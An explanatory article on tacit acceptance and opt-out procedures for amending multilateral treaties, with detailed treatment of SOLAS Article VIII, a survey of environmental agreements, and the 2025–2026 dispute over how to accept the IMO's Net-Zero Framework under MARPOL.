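# Tacit Acceptance and Opt-Out Amendment Procedures in Multilateral Treaties

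## How treaties are amended and what silence can mean

A treaty amendment is a change to the text of a treaty already in force among its parties, which are the states and organisations (such as the European Union) that have joined it. In treaties with many parties, the technical details usually need amending first, such as which chemicals to ban, how to build a hull, or how many fish a fleet may catch. Drafters often put these details in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. The Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, limits its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters and gives them their own amendment procedure, while a change to the main text needs acceptance by three fourths of the parties.

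Some rules for amending annexes do not require ratification. Once the parties adopt an amendment, any party that stays silent for a fixed period counts as having accepted it. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance. Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, also gives the names contracting out, opting out and negative ratification. Marciniak reports that the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation is generally considered the first multilateral treaty to use the procedure.

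Rules on artificial intelligence contain similar technical numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a rule applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### From proposal to entry into force

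A party, or a body that the treaty set up, proposes an amendment. The parties then adopt it by vote or by consensus, which fixes the wording but does not yet bind anyone. The next step is acceptance, in which each government declares that it agrees to the new text. Once enough governments have done so, the amendment enters into force and binds the parties it covers.

Governments are asked to approve a treaty text twice, first at the meeting and then at home through ratification. IMO's *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (the UN agency for shipping), traces ratification to the days of slow communications, when governments wanted to check that their envoys had not exceeded instructions. Governments now use the interval before ratification mostly to pass legislation and meet constitutional requirements. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international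 law*, points out that the officials who negotiate a treaty and the politicians who ratify it may also understand the national interest differently. Pavel calls the arrangement redundant because the same state gets several chances to veto the same text.

Early shipping conventions usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it could enter into force, which caused delays. IMO notes that amending a convention therefore normally took more acceptances than bringing the original into force.

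The number of acceptances required can rise while an amendment is pending. If the rule is two thirds of current parties, a treaty with 100 parties needs 67 acceptances, but 80 if twenty more states join in the meantime. A United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties calls this the "moving target" approach and recommends a fixed number, or a fraction tied to a date, instead. The 2002 agreement on the privileges and immunities of the International Criminal Court, for example, requires acceptance by two thirds of the states that were parties on the day of adoption.

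### The default: no acceptance, no obligation

If a treaty has no amendment clause, its parties can still amend it under the general rules codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 39, parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. Most important here, an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it (Article 40(4)).

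A successful amendment can leave two versions of the treaty in force at once. States that accepted the amendment apply the new text among themselves and the old text towards states that did not. A state that joins the treaty later is bound by the amended version unless it declares otherwise, but it also applies the old text towards states that did not accept the amendment.

The default rules for the earlier steps are no easier to meet. As *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) summarises them, adoption needs unanimity, except at an international conference, where two thirds is enough. Entry into force then needs acceptance by all parties, or by the number that brought the original treaty into force. Articles 39 and 40 both let a treaty set different rules, so a treaty can provide for tacit acceptance instead.

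Without a tacit acceptance clause, the meaning of a state's silence is uncertain. Depending on the circumstances, it can amount to acceptance, acquiescence or even opposition. In 1962 the International Court of Justice considered whether Siam had recognised Cambodia's sovereignty over the temple of Preah Vihear. When a Siamese prince visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him as host, and Siam did not react. The court treated that failure to react as tacit recognition. A tacit acceptance clause avoids this kind of argument because the parties agree in advance what silence will mean, on which subject and by what date.

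### Three choices, and two kinds of objection

Drafters of an amendment procedure have to decide who adopts an amendment, how parties accept it, and whom the result binds.

A treaty can require all parties or only a majority to adopt an amendment, counting either every party or only those present and voting. Acceptance can be explicit (a positive act, normally ratification) or tacit. The amendment may then bind only the parties that accepted it (opt-in), all parties except those that objected (opt-out), or all parties whether or not they accepted it. Some treaties instead make parties choose between accepting an amendment and leaving. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, once enough members have ratified an amendment, the rest have 90 days to do the same or they cease to be members.

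Bélanger and Morin, political scientists at Laval University, allow five settings for each of the three choices, counting "no rule" as a setting. That makes 124 possible procedures, excluding the case with no rules at all. They found 52 of these in environmental agreements.

The word "objection" causes a lot of confusion because it covers two acts with different effects. A blocking objection, alone or with enough others, stops the amendment for every party. An opt-out lets the amendment take effect for every party except the state that makes it. A government reading a tacit acceptance clause needs to know which of the two its objection would be.

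In a hypothetical case, a treaty has 100 parties and an annex with a pollution limit. At a meeting, 92 vote to tighten the limit and 8 vote against. The 8 then object in writing. The other 92 are content with the change, but most of their governments are busy with other things, and only 40 have ratified it by the end of the set period.

| Rule | Effect of the 8 objections | Parties bound at the end of the period |
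|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance: in force after 67 ratifications, for ratifying parties only | None | 0 |
| Tacit acceptance, more than one third can block, no opt-out | None, since blocking takes 34 | 100 |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Each frees the state that made it | 92 |
| Majority vote binds every party, no objections allowed | None | 100 |

Suppose slow ratifications eventually bring the explicit rule to its threshold of 67. The amendment then binds 67 parties. The other 33 are the 8 objectors and 25 states that voted for the change but never ratified it. Under the opt-out rule, the 8 objectors are still not bound, but the 25 slow states are, and the amendment takes effect sooner. Tacit acceptance therefore has little effect on determined opponents that can opt out. It mostly affects states that are willing but slow and, less happily, states that were not paying attention.

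Under a blocking rule, the outcome depends on how many objections are required. If one is enough, the eight objecting states prevent the amendment from binding anyone. The threshold doesn't have to be a number of states. Under SOLAS, the ship safety convention, either one third of the parties or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage can block an amendment, so eight states with large shipping registries might be enough. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) describes some tacit procedures that combine the two kinds of objection, letting a set share of parties reject an amendment outright and a single state exempt itself from one that survives.

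The number of states that opt out understates how much they divide a treaty. Bélanger and Morin suggest thinking of a treaty as a bundle of commitments between pairs of states. With six parties there are 15 pairs. If one party opts out, 5 of the 15 stay under the old text, and if two opt out, 9 do. In the invented treaty there are 4,950 pairs, and the eight opt-outs leave 764 of them, about 15 per cent, under the old limit. Under the explicit rule with 67 ratifications, the figure is 55 per cent. Counting pairs makes more sense for trade rules, where each state has obligations to every other state, than for a pollution limit, where what matters is how much the objectors emit. Treaties of both kinds can still be split by opt-outs. Bélanger and Morin give the example of the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, under which Australia had accepted none of the 20 substances added to the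 original list.

### What 691 environmental agreements show

The best count of these arrangements comes from Bélanger and Morin, who read 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment rules in 335 of them. Some agreements have several procedures, typically one for the main text and another for annexes, so the total came to 491. Bélanger and Morin sorted 489 of these by how much power each gives to a single unwilling party. The wording of the other two was too unclear to classify.

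| Type | What one unwilling party can do | Procedures | Share of the 491 | Mean amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Stop the amendment for everyone | 166 | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Stop adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 100 | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | Stay out, but not stop the others | 193 | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | Accept the result or leave the treaty | 30 | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

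More than half of the procedures still let one state prevent an amendment from being adopted or from entering into force for all parties, which surprised Bélanger and Morin. Amendment clauses have become much more common. About a third of new agreements had one until the end of the 1960s, and almost 70 per cent did by the early 2000s, but the mix of procedure types stayed about the same throughout.

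Agreements with an amendment clause averaged 1.42 amendments each, against 0.10 for agreements without one. Among the four types of procedure, Soft Majority treaties averaged about three times as many amendments as Hard Veto treaties. The easier rule probably produces some of the extra amendments, but negotiators who expect to revise a list of species every few years also have good reason to write an easy rule for revising it, so the need for amendments may explain both the rule and the amendments. Over half of the procedures written only for annexes, where frequent small changes happen, are of the Soft Majority type. The averages also count all of a treaty's amendments, regardless of which procedure each one went through.

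Bélanger and Morin merged explicit and tacit acceptance when they reduced 52 combinations to four types. Their Soft Majority type therefore includes both opt-in treaties, where a state stays out by doing nothing, and opt-out treaties, where it must object in writing. Their figures from before the merging allow a rough separation. In total, 74 procedures exempt only the parties that object, 69 of them for annexes alone. Soft Majority contains 52 of these procedures, roughly a quarter of its 193. The figure of 2.75 covers the whole type, so it cannot show whether the opt-out treaties were amended more often than the opt-in ones.

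In the survey, treaties with the United States or Russia as a party use Hard Veto procedures more often than usual and Hard Majority procedures less often. Bélanger and Morin suggest that materially dominant states do not want to trade their bargaining power for a rule that lets others change the treaty without them. That's plausible, and it fits their finding that Hard Veto agreements tend to have one party much richer than the rest.

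Still, these are correlations, and Bélanger and Morin offer their explanation as a hypothesis to test. Hard Veto treaties are small, with a median of eight parties, so a state that joins many small regional agreements will end up with many vetoes whether or not it favors them. The reverse seems to be true of China, which is strongly associated with Soft Majority rules. It had signed only 90 of the agreements, against an average of 174 for the other states compared, and those it signed were mostly large. We also can't tell from the figures who wanted the veto. The United States may have insisted on one, or the other parties may have offered it to get the United States to join. And the sample covers only environmental agreements, so the percentages can't safely be applied to aviation or arms control.

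### The argument over consent

Bélanger and Morin count 16 of these procedures that can bind a state against its will, all of the Hard Majority type. Most concern minor matters. The International Plant Protection Convention, for example, binds dissenters only to amendments that create no new obligations. A few are more serious, including those of the African Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone Treaty and the Abidjan Convention on the West and Central African coast, but Bélanger and Morin found that nobody had ever amended those treaties.

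Helfer, a law professor, would arrive at a much larger number. He defines lawmaking as nonconsensual when it binds a member state that has not ratified, acceded to "or otherwise affirmatively accepted" the obligation. A state that missed the deadline to opt out has not affirmatively accepted anything, so his definition covers tacit amendments. For Bélanger and Morin, the chance to opt out is enough to preserve consent. Scott leans the same way in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, arguing that innovations in environmental treaties stretch the traditional principle of consent without departing from it significantly. The disagreement is about whether a chance to refuse counts as agreement, not about how the procedures work.

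The difference between explicit and tacit acceptance hardly matters to a foreign ministry with a large legal department, which reads every notice and objects when it wants to. It matters more to a small ministry. Bélanger and Morin describe a fear that states, especially those with limited diplomatic capabilities, will find themselves bound by obligations they never consented to, and trace it to a 1976 article by A. O. Adede on amendment procedures at the shipping organisation. A small ministry that does nothing is not bound under explicit acceptance, but under tacit acceptance it is bound unless it finds the amendment, works out what it means for domestic industry, gets a decision from ministers and files an objection before the deadline.

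Guzman (2012), by contrast, argues in *Against Consent* that if any state can refuse any new rule, only changes that benefit every affected state will be adopted. Reforms that would help most states but not all of them fail along with the bad ones. Guzman calls this a status quo bias and thinks lawyers have almost entirely ignored it. He also doubts that consent does much to secure compliance, which is the usual defence of requiring it. He points out that many developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement because membership required it, and compliance has been a major issue ever since. He adds that an imperfectly obeyed rule, such as the ban on war crimes, can still be worth having. However, he does not propose tacit amendment, but suggests that states give more weight to non-binding norms from international tribunals and organisations. His argument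 supports tacit amendment only in part, since a state determined to refuse a new rule can still do so by opting out.

Defenders of these procedures argue that a state consents to later amendments when it joins a treaty, because it has read the amendment clause and knows its obligations will change over time. Helfer rejects this argument, citing the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who calls anticipatory consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because agreeing to a voting procedure is not agreeing to whatever the vote produces. Helfer's own objection is more practical. International law has no police, so a state can ignore a new obligation it finds too burdensome, and having endorsed the procedure does not reduce the burden. He also thinks leaving the treaty is often hard in practice.

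Tomuschat's argument is strong against an open-ended power to amend by majority with no opt-out, but much weaker against a tacit acceptance clause confined to a technical annex. There, the state knew roughly what kind of change to expect and can reject each amendment by letter. Advance consent seems a fair description of that arrangement, as long as the state is able to review the notices it receives, which was Adede's concern.

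Pavel reports the legal philosopher Samantha Besson's view that the consent requirement helps small and weak states resist domination by large ones. Pavel argues that unrestricted consent can undermine sovereignty, because it gives every other state the same unlimited freedom to act, and a state's independence depends on others respecting rules they cannot opt out of. Bélanger and Morin's figures fit poorly with the idea that the veto protects small states, since the procedures with the strongest vetoes often appear in treaties that include a superpower. Small states may value the veto too, but they have less to bargain with when another state uses it.

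Negotiators have reduced the problem by rarely relaxing every rule at once. Helfer observes that treaties with majority adoption typically keep ratification, while parties usually adopt tacit amendments by consensus, so few states have reason to object when the objection period begins. This also limits the evidence on how these procedures work when parties disagree. Writing in 2007 about environmental treaties, Helfer noted that governments had used them only where they largely agreed on the need to act, and that nobody had yet tested them on parties that fundamentally disagreed.

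## SOLAS: ship safety rules that a large minority can block

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank, and replaced it in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version is still in force. Its amendment clause, Article VIII, is probably the best-known tacit acceptance rule. Governments wrote it because the previous amendment rule had failed completely.

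### Seven sets of amendments, none in force

Governments meant to keep the 1960 convention current by amending it periodically. They adopted seven sets of amendments, one each in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969 and 1971, and two in 1973. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, none entered into force.

Under the 1960 rule, an amendment normally needed a two-thirds vote in the Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body responsible for ship safety, and another in the IMO's Assembly. Two thirds of the parties, including two thirds of the governments on the committee, then had to accept it in writing. Twelve months later it would bind every party except those that had declared they did not accept it.

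Under the 1960 rule, an amendment could already bind a state that stayed silent, but only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments could also vote that an amendment was so important that any state still rejecting it a year after it took effect would cease to be a party. No amendment ever took effect under the 1960 rule.

Fifteen acceptances were enough to bring the convention into force in 1965, but the number needed for an amendment kept rising as states joined. The World Meteorological Organization's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960 and 1974* describes the procedure as very slow and mentions no campaign against any of the amendments. An amendment can fail under such a rule even if no state opposes it.

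The 1966 and 1967 amendments dealt with fire protection and followed a series of fires on passenger ships. The 1974 conference put them into a new convention, along with the other pending changes and the tacit acceptance rule. But the new convention needed explicit acceptance too, by 25 states with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, and it took effect only on 25 May 1980. The 1966 fire rules therefore became binding about 14 years after governments adopted them. Until then, governments could apply them voluntarily to their own ships.

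### Article VIII, step by step

Any party can propose an amendment. The IMO's Secretary-General circulates the proposal to all IMO members and all SOLAS parties at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every SOLAS party may take part in that meeting, even if it does not belong to the IMO. The treaty calls this larger body the expanded Maritime Safety Committee. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least one third of all parties must be present.

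The IMO then sends the adopted text to every party, and the acceptance period begins. It lasts two years unless the committee, by the same two-thirds majority, sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment counts as accepted at the end of the period unless objections come from more than one third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. If accepted, it enters into force six months later.

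The committee writes the dates of acceptance and entry into force into the adopting resolution. For example, a resolution published by the UK government (2020) sets acceptance for 1 July 2015, unless enough parties object, and entry into force for 1 January 2016. An amendment takes at least about 18 months to enter into force after adoption, or 24 months counting the circulation period.

If every party votes and an amendment is adopted, at most one third of the parties can have opposed it, which is too few to block it afterwards by headcount. They can still block it if they register half the world's shipping tonnage. If only a third of the parties attend, two ninths of all parties can adopt an amendment, and it will take effect if the other seven ninths do nothing. Under the 1960 rule, it would have failed if they did nothing.

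Tacit acceptance does not apply to the treaty's articles or to Chapter I of the annex, which deals with surveys of ships and the inspection of foreign ships in port. Changes to either still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties and bind only the parties that accept them.

Two texts adopted on 11 November 1988 show how much the acceptance procedure matters. One set new rules for maritime distress radio, and the other was a protocol to harmonise ship surveys. The radio rules, which WMO calls the biggest change to maritime communications since the invention of radio, fell under tacit acceptance and were in force by February 1992. The protocol needed explicit acceptance by 15 states with half the world's tonnage. It was still not in force eight years after its adoption. WMO's account, which runs to December 1996, lists 25 acceptances but only 26 per cent of tonnage. The protocol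 would have saved shipowners money by letting them combine surveys that could otherwise put a ship in dry dock twice.

### What happens to a state that objects

Under SOLAS, a state's objection counts towards the number needed to block an amendment. If the block fails, the same objection exempts that state from the amendment until it withdraws the objection.

A state that objects to an amendment is exempt from it, but the parties that accepted the amendment no longer have to recognise the certificates of that state's ships on the matters the amendment covers. Ships carry these certificates to prove to foreign ports that they meet SOLAS standards, so a shipowner under that flag may save the cost of new equipment and then have trouble in port. France entered a reservation, calling this provision contrary to international law and refusing to recognise its use against French ships.

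A government that agrees with an amendment but can't implement it in time has a milder option than objecting, and for most governments in difficulty it is the better one. Before the amendment enters into force, the government can exempt itself for up to one year, or longer if the committee allowed for that at adoption. Other parties must still recognise its certificates during the exemption.

### The security rules of December 2002

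The ship and port security rules that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 show how the amendment timetable works when new rules are urgent. They required security plans and designated security officers for ships and port facilities. A conference of SOLAS parties adopted them, which Article VIII allows if one third of the parties support calling one. Amendments adopted by a conference follow the same acceptance procedure as those adopted by the committee, unless the conference decides otherwise.

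| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | The conference adopts the rules by a two-thirds majority |
| By 1 January 2003 | The IMO has to send the text to all parties, to leave a full year for objections |
| 1 January 2004 | The rules count as accepted, since too few parties have objected |
| 1 July 2004 | The rules enter into force |

The process took less than 19 months, close to the minimum. A government that never answered the IMO's notice was bound on 1 July 2004 along with the other parties.

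The 2002 conference could have shortened the timetable but did not, even for rules that governments considered urgent. In the early 1990s the Secretary-General had proposed an emergency timetable that would cut the time from circulation to entry into force from 24 months to 15. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed and thought it could make the change through tacit acceptance. A conference in May 1994 had doubts, understandably, because the timetable is in an article of the convention and tacit acceptance does not apply to the articles. It settled on a resolution that allows a conference to shorten the acceptance period to six months in exceptional circumstances, which reduces the total to 18 months.

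### The record since 1974

i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* lists 58 entries for amendments adopted from 1981 to May 2018, all with a date of entry into force. The number of separate amendments is slightly different, because a few resolutions appear twice with different dates and the list omits the 1988 radio rules. Governments have adopted more since then. Either way, the contrast with the 1960 convention is enormous.

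The list notes one objection, made by the United Kingdom in December 1993 to amendments on the stability of existing roll-on/roll-off ferries. The amendments entered into force the following October. The list gives no reason for the objection, but the UK may not have wanted weaker rules, since it had proposed tougher ferry rules after the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing 193 people.

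The notes list two other states that took extra time. Egypt applied the December 1992 fire safety amendments a year after they took effect elsewhere. Panama, which runs one of the world's largest ship registries, also delayed by a year a 1994 rule on the organisations that carry out ship surveys. Both delays match the standard one-year limit on exemptions.

No amendment seems to have been blocked. The i-law list cannot prove this because it covers only amendments that took effect. WMO's account is better evidence for the early years because it describes amendments by date of adoption. Every set it describes from 1981 to 1996 that fell under tacit acceptance later took effect.

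Governments still disagree about ship safety, but they mostly settle their disagreements before adoption or leave the disputed part out. After the ferry Estonia sank in 1994, a panel of experts proposed that ferry stability rules account for water on the vehicle deck. The 1995 conference did not accept this as a worldwide rule, but let groups of states agree on regional requirements. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework for shipping emissions has also stalled at adoption, which governments postponed again in December 2026, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

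The committee's May 2026 session followed the usual pattern. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that 125 SOLAS parties unanimously adopted amendments on radio and navigation equipment. They also adopted changes to the code on life-saving appliances, but first removed a new table defining which ships the code applied to, because it might have unintentionally affected existing ships. Governments agreed on the radio and navigation amendments even though they split at the same session over a non-binding resolution on Iran's actions in the Strait of Hormuz, which passed by 59 votes to 2 with 33 abstentions.

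The blocking rule may have worked partly by encouraging majorities to compromise before a vote, but a record of successful amendments can't show how often that happened.

### A four-year timetable

According to IMO's general guide, amendments take 18 to 24 months to enter into force. Many do, but others take much longer.

| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry doors and emergency lighting | April 1988 | October 1989 | 18 |
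| Distress radio system | November 1988 | February 1992 | 39 |
| Safety management by shipping companies | May 1994 | July 1998 | 49 |
| Ship and port security | December 2002 | July 2004 | 19 |
| Amendments of May 2016 | May 2016 | January 2020 | 43 |
| Amendments of May 2018 | May 2018 | January 2020 | 19 |
| Transfer of pilots to and from ships | June 2025 | January 2028 | 30 |
| Radio and navigation equipment | May 2026 | January 2028 | 19 |

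The recent differences come mostly from a timetable that the IMO chose. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed in 1991 that SOLAS amendments should take effect only once every four years, but later let the practice lapse. Between 2010 and 2017, amendments took effect on 13 different dates. The committee brought the cycle back in IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014). The dates in the restored cycle are 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and 2032.

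An amendment must be adopted at least 18 months before one of these dates or wait for the next. The cut-off for January 2028 was 1 July 2026. An amendment that just met this cut-off takes effect after 18 months, but one adopted a day later takes five and a half years. If adoptions were spread evenly over time, the average wait would be three and a half years, well above the IMO's 18 to 24 months. In practice, the committee can schedule adoptions shortly before a cut-off, but some of the waiting then happens before adoption.

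The guidance allows the committee to act sooner after a serious accident or near miss if similar incidents are likely across much of the world fleet and the existing rules are inadequate. The committee can also act sooner when another body's rules change and the problem can't wait for the next date. Some technical codes, such as the one on dangerous goods, have their own cycles.

Governments can also apply an amendment before it binds them. In IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025), the committee encouraged them to do this with the new rules on pilot transfers. This helps when a government is willing and ready but puts no pressure on others.

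A rule can take still longer to apply to ships already at sea. Unless it expressly provides otherwise, an amendment on ship structure applies only to ships whose construction begins after it enters into force. Governments applied the 1992 ferry stability rules to existing ships too, but phased them in over 11 years because of the cost of rebuilding older ships.

### Autonomous ships: long drafting, short acceptance

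Acceptance can be a small part of the total time it takes to bring in new rules, as the code for autonomous ships shows. The code covers cargo ships that operate with little or no human crew, some of them controlled remotely from shore. The IMO's committees began reviewing their existing rules for such ships in 2018, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code.

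According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will try the code out during an "experience-building phase", and work on a mandatory version is due in 2028. The IMO plans to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, with a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding, and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

If the plan holds, about 14 years will pass between the first review and a binding rule. The minimum period for objections accounts for one of those years, and the wait before entry into force for another six months. Most of the remaining time is spent working out what the rule should be. At the May session, for instance, governments let each flag state decide whether existing training standards for seafarers should apply to people who operate ships from shore. They postponed detailed guidance on training until they had more experience. They also ran out of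 time to design the experience-building phase and left that work to the December 2026 session.

Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036, the next usual date in the IMO's four-year cycle. Adoption on 1 July 2030 would be exactly 18 months before January 2032, so even a short delay would normally push the mandatory code to January 2036. The working group accepted that its timetable was ambitious but kept the 2030 target, which it said it might need to revisit. Cutting the acceptance period from twelve months to six would give the drafters six more months to meet the January 2032 date, but this would make little difference because it would not resolve any of the questions they still have to answer.

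## Shipping emissions, 2025 to 2026: a dispute over tacit acceptance

MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, has an amendment clause much like the one in SOLAS. Governments routinely used its tacit acceptance procedure for about fifty years. In October 2025 the United States asked them not to use it for the Net-Zero Framework, a set of climate rules for shipping. Governments have since postponed adopting the framework twice and have not voted on the American request.

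The framework would add a chapter to MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution and energy efficiency. It would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which, according to IMO, produce more than 85 per cent of shipping's emissions. Each ship's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, counted from the production of the fuel to its use on board, would have to stay within a limit that tightens every year. A ship over the limit would have to cover the excess by using credits from cleaner ships or paying into a new IMO fund. IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course for net zero* (2025) puts the highest charge at $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The fund would reward ships that use the cleanest fuels and help developing countries with the transition. Most opposition is to the charge and the fund.

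### Two ways to accept an annex amendment

Under Article 16 of MARPOL (reproduced by the IEA Database Project), an annex amendment starts as it would under SOLAS. It is circulated for six months and then needs a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting in the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee. Only the 108 parties to Annex VI can vote on adopting the framework, and abstentions don't count. After adoption there are two possible routes.

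| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| When the amendment counts as accepted | After a set period of at least ten months, unless enough parties object | Once two thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, have accepted it |
| How many of the 108 parties can stop it | 36, by objecting, or fewer if they have half the tonnage | 37, by doing nothing, or fewer if the rest lack half the tonnage |
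| Entry into force | Six months later, so at least 16 months after adoption | Six months later, on a date nobody can know at adoption |
| Parties bound | All except those that opt out | Only those that have accepted |

Tacit acceptance is the default, but the committee can choose explicit acceptance when it adopts the amendment. Normally it keeps the default and writes the dates into the adopting resolution, as under SOLAS.

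Article 16 does not specify the majority needed to choose between tacit and explicit acceptance. IMO committees ordinarily decide by simple majority, so requiring explicit acceptance may be easier than adopting the amendment, which takes two thirds. But the choice may also need two thirds, because the acceptance procedure is part of the draft being adopted. Sapphire Ross of the campaign group Opportunity Green, quoted in ENGINE's *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026), expected one vote on the acceptance procedure and another on adoption.

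Under the tacit route, a party can opt out by declaring that it does not accept the amendment, or that the amendment first needs its express approval. It then counts as a non-party to MARPOL for that amendment only. This gives a state with a large shipping registry limited protection, because Article 5 requires parties to apply the convention to non-parties' ships as far as necessary to avoid treating them more favourably. Its ships would probably still face the fuel standard when they called at ports in states that had not opted out. A government that wants to protect its ships from the charge therefore has good reason to block the amendment entirely.

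### October 2025: a vote to adjourn

The committee approved the draft framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, after Saudi Arabia forced a vote. The United States had pulled out of the talks. Approval only cleared the text for circulation, but the same votes would have been enough to adopt it, since adoption takes two thirds of the states voting yes or no, and 63 is about 80 per cent of 79. IMarEST wrote that adoption would take 73 states, which is too high, because two thirds would be 72 even if all 108 parties voted yes or no, and abstentions lower the number.

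The majority was less secure than it looked. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, observed that many states with strong views had abstained, and the United States campaigned against the framework over the summer. The committee met again from 14 to 17 October to adopt the framework. On 15 October the United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked for explicit acceptance. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, most countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. The committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, reached the same conclusion but sent the question to a drafting group. The group's text included both options, according to the *MEPC ES 2 Meeting Summary* by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

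The committee never reviewed that text. On the Friday, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) reports that the committee came close to voting on the acceptance route before the adjournment.

India called the tacit procedure crucial on the Wednesday and supported the adjournment two days later, so the 57 votes for adjournment can't be read as support for explicit acceptance. The vote was also on whether to adjourn, not whether to adopt. The figures add up to 127 states, so at least 19 of them were not parties to Annex VI and could not have voted on adoption. The motion passed by eight votes, and the totals alone don't show whether it would have passed if only the parties had voted.

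But support had clearly fallen since April. ENGINE counts 15 countries, including China, India and Panama, that had approved the draft and then voted for the adjournment. Another ten, including Greece and Japan, had approved the draft but then abstained, so at most 38 of the original 63 supporters voted against the adjournment.

### Why the route mattered

The draft contained fixed dates and required ships to start monitoring their fuel emissions on 1 January 2028. Tacit acceptance could have brought the rules into force as early as February 2027, 16 months after the October session, although BIMCO expected late 2027.

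Explicit acceptance would have left the date of entry into force uncertain. If the last necessary ratification had arrived in 2030, two years of the framework's obligations would already have passed. BIMCO found it unclear what would happen to requirements dated before entry into force and could not rule out that some would apply retroactively. Shipowners choosing engines for vessels that will sail for decades would have had to guess which requirements would apply. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned of uncertainty lasting "years or decades" and said this uncertainty was stopping companies from investing in cleaner ships.

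The tonnage condition gives a few states great influence under either procedure. By Ross's figures, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have 46.5 per cent of the world's deadweight tonnage. MARPOL counts gross tonnage, so their share under the treaty will differ somewhat. Under tacit acceptance, these three would need only a little more tonnage on their side to block an adopted amendment. Under explicit acceptance, if they did not accept, the amendment would need the support of states with about 93 per cent of the remaining tonnage.

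The same states could therefore stop the framework by either route. Tacit acceptance would require them to object in writing, within a fixed period, to a rule that two thirds of the voting parties had just adopted, while under explicit acceptance they could leave it pending in their parliaments. Brazil's delegate told the October session that "explicit acceptance sometimes simply does not work."

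The adjournment also disrupted the timetable. For the rules to be in force by 1 January 2028, governments had to adopt them by 1 September 2026, but the IMO provisionally scheduled the resumed session for 4 December 2026, three months too late. The dates in the draft would have needed changing even if every opponent of the rules had come to support them. According to Zafeiropoulos (2026), in *The IMO Deferred the Price. It Didn't Defer the Paperwork*, the IMO's Secretary-General has warned that any substantive change to the text must circulate for another six months before adoption.

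### Does a charge belong in a technical annex?

One objection, which several governments raised while the framework was being drafted, is that a charge on emissions goes beyond MARPOL's purpose. Article 16 gives this objection some basis, because it requires an annex amendment to "relate to the substance" of that annex and be consistent with the convention's articles. The IMO's legal division advised that MARPOL could include the charge if the parties so decided. Several delegations still argued at a working group in November 2026 that mandatory contributions of any kind fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

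If those delegations are right, choosing explicit acceptance for the annex amendment would not solve the problem, because the scope limit applies under either procedure. Governments would need to put the charge elsewhere, perhaps in a new annex, which always requires explicit acceptance. The scope argument is much stronger against the fund than against the fuel standard, because Annex VI already contains rules on ships' energy efficiency and carbon intensity, and a limit on the greenhouse gases from fuel is a fairly natural addition.

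The American case rests more on the size of the change. In October the United States said that supporters were using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal", and in a paper of March 2026 it called the procedure "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". Article 16 sets no limit on how costly or important a tacit amendment may be. It does let the committee require explicit acceptance, but does not specify the circumstances. The United States was asking to use this option, which MARPOL has always contained, although Lloyd's List described the request as a change to the rules.

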